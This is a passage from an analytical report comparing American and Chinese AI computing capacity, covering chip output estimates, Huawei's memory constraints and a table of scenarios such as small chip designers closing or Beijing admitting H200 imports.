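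American companies add far more AI computing power than China does. Five of them owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they buy the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they will add about 16 million H100-equivalents, nine times China's total from all sources and 15 times its domestic output. This estimate leaves out other American buyers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Institute for Progress estimates that if China got no imported or smuggled chips, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. That range is higher partly because the institute's estimate of Huawei's output is much lower than Epoch AI's.

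Domestic chips also depend on imported memory. Chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory make up 34% of the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 and 43% of their total computing power. The rest would provide about 0.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, hardly more than its total expected output for 2026.

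By 2028, Huawei's slower chips will account for more of its gap with Nvidia in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

### What a failure or a reopened border would change

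The smallest designers provide very little of China's computing power. MetaX, Iluvatar and the companies too small for a separate entry in the 2025 count shipped about 30% of non-Huawei domestic chips. If they have the same share of non-Huawei computing power in 2026, they would provide about 66,000 H100-equivalents. If they closed and rivals used 90% of their wafers to make chips that were 20% worse, China would lose about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

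| Event | Change in computing power added in a year (H100-equivalents) | Compared with domestic output |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest designers close and rivals use most of their wafers | −18,000 | −2% |
| The smallest designers close and nobody replaces them | −66,000 | −6% |
| Huawei loses half a year's output | −440,000 | −40% |
| Beijing admits the H200s waiting in Hong Kong | +600,000 | +55% |

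Rivals would replace some of Huawei's lost output, but probably not within six months. DeepSeek, for example, couldn't quickly switch its Inner Mongolia data centre from 160,000 Ascend chips to another company's.

The 600,000 H200s would probably add to China's computing power without displacing many domestic chips. Huawei already can't meet demand, and the Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep reserving part of the market for Chinese suppliers. Smaller designers might lose customers who had bought their chips only because they couldn't get Nvidia's. Even if all the smallest designers closed as a result, the H200s would provide about nine times the computing power of the chips those designers produce in a year.

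Letting those chips in would also make China look less self-sufficient. By the estimates above, domestic chips provide 79% of the computing power that China adds at home in 2026. Another 600,000 H200s would lower the domestic chips' share to 55%, but would raise the total that China adds at home and abroad by a third.
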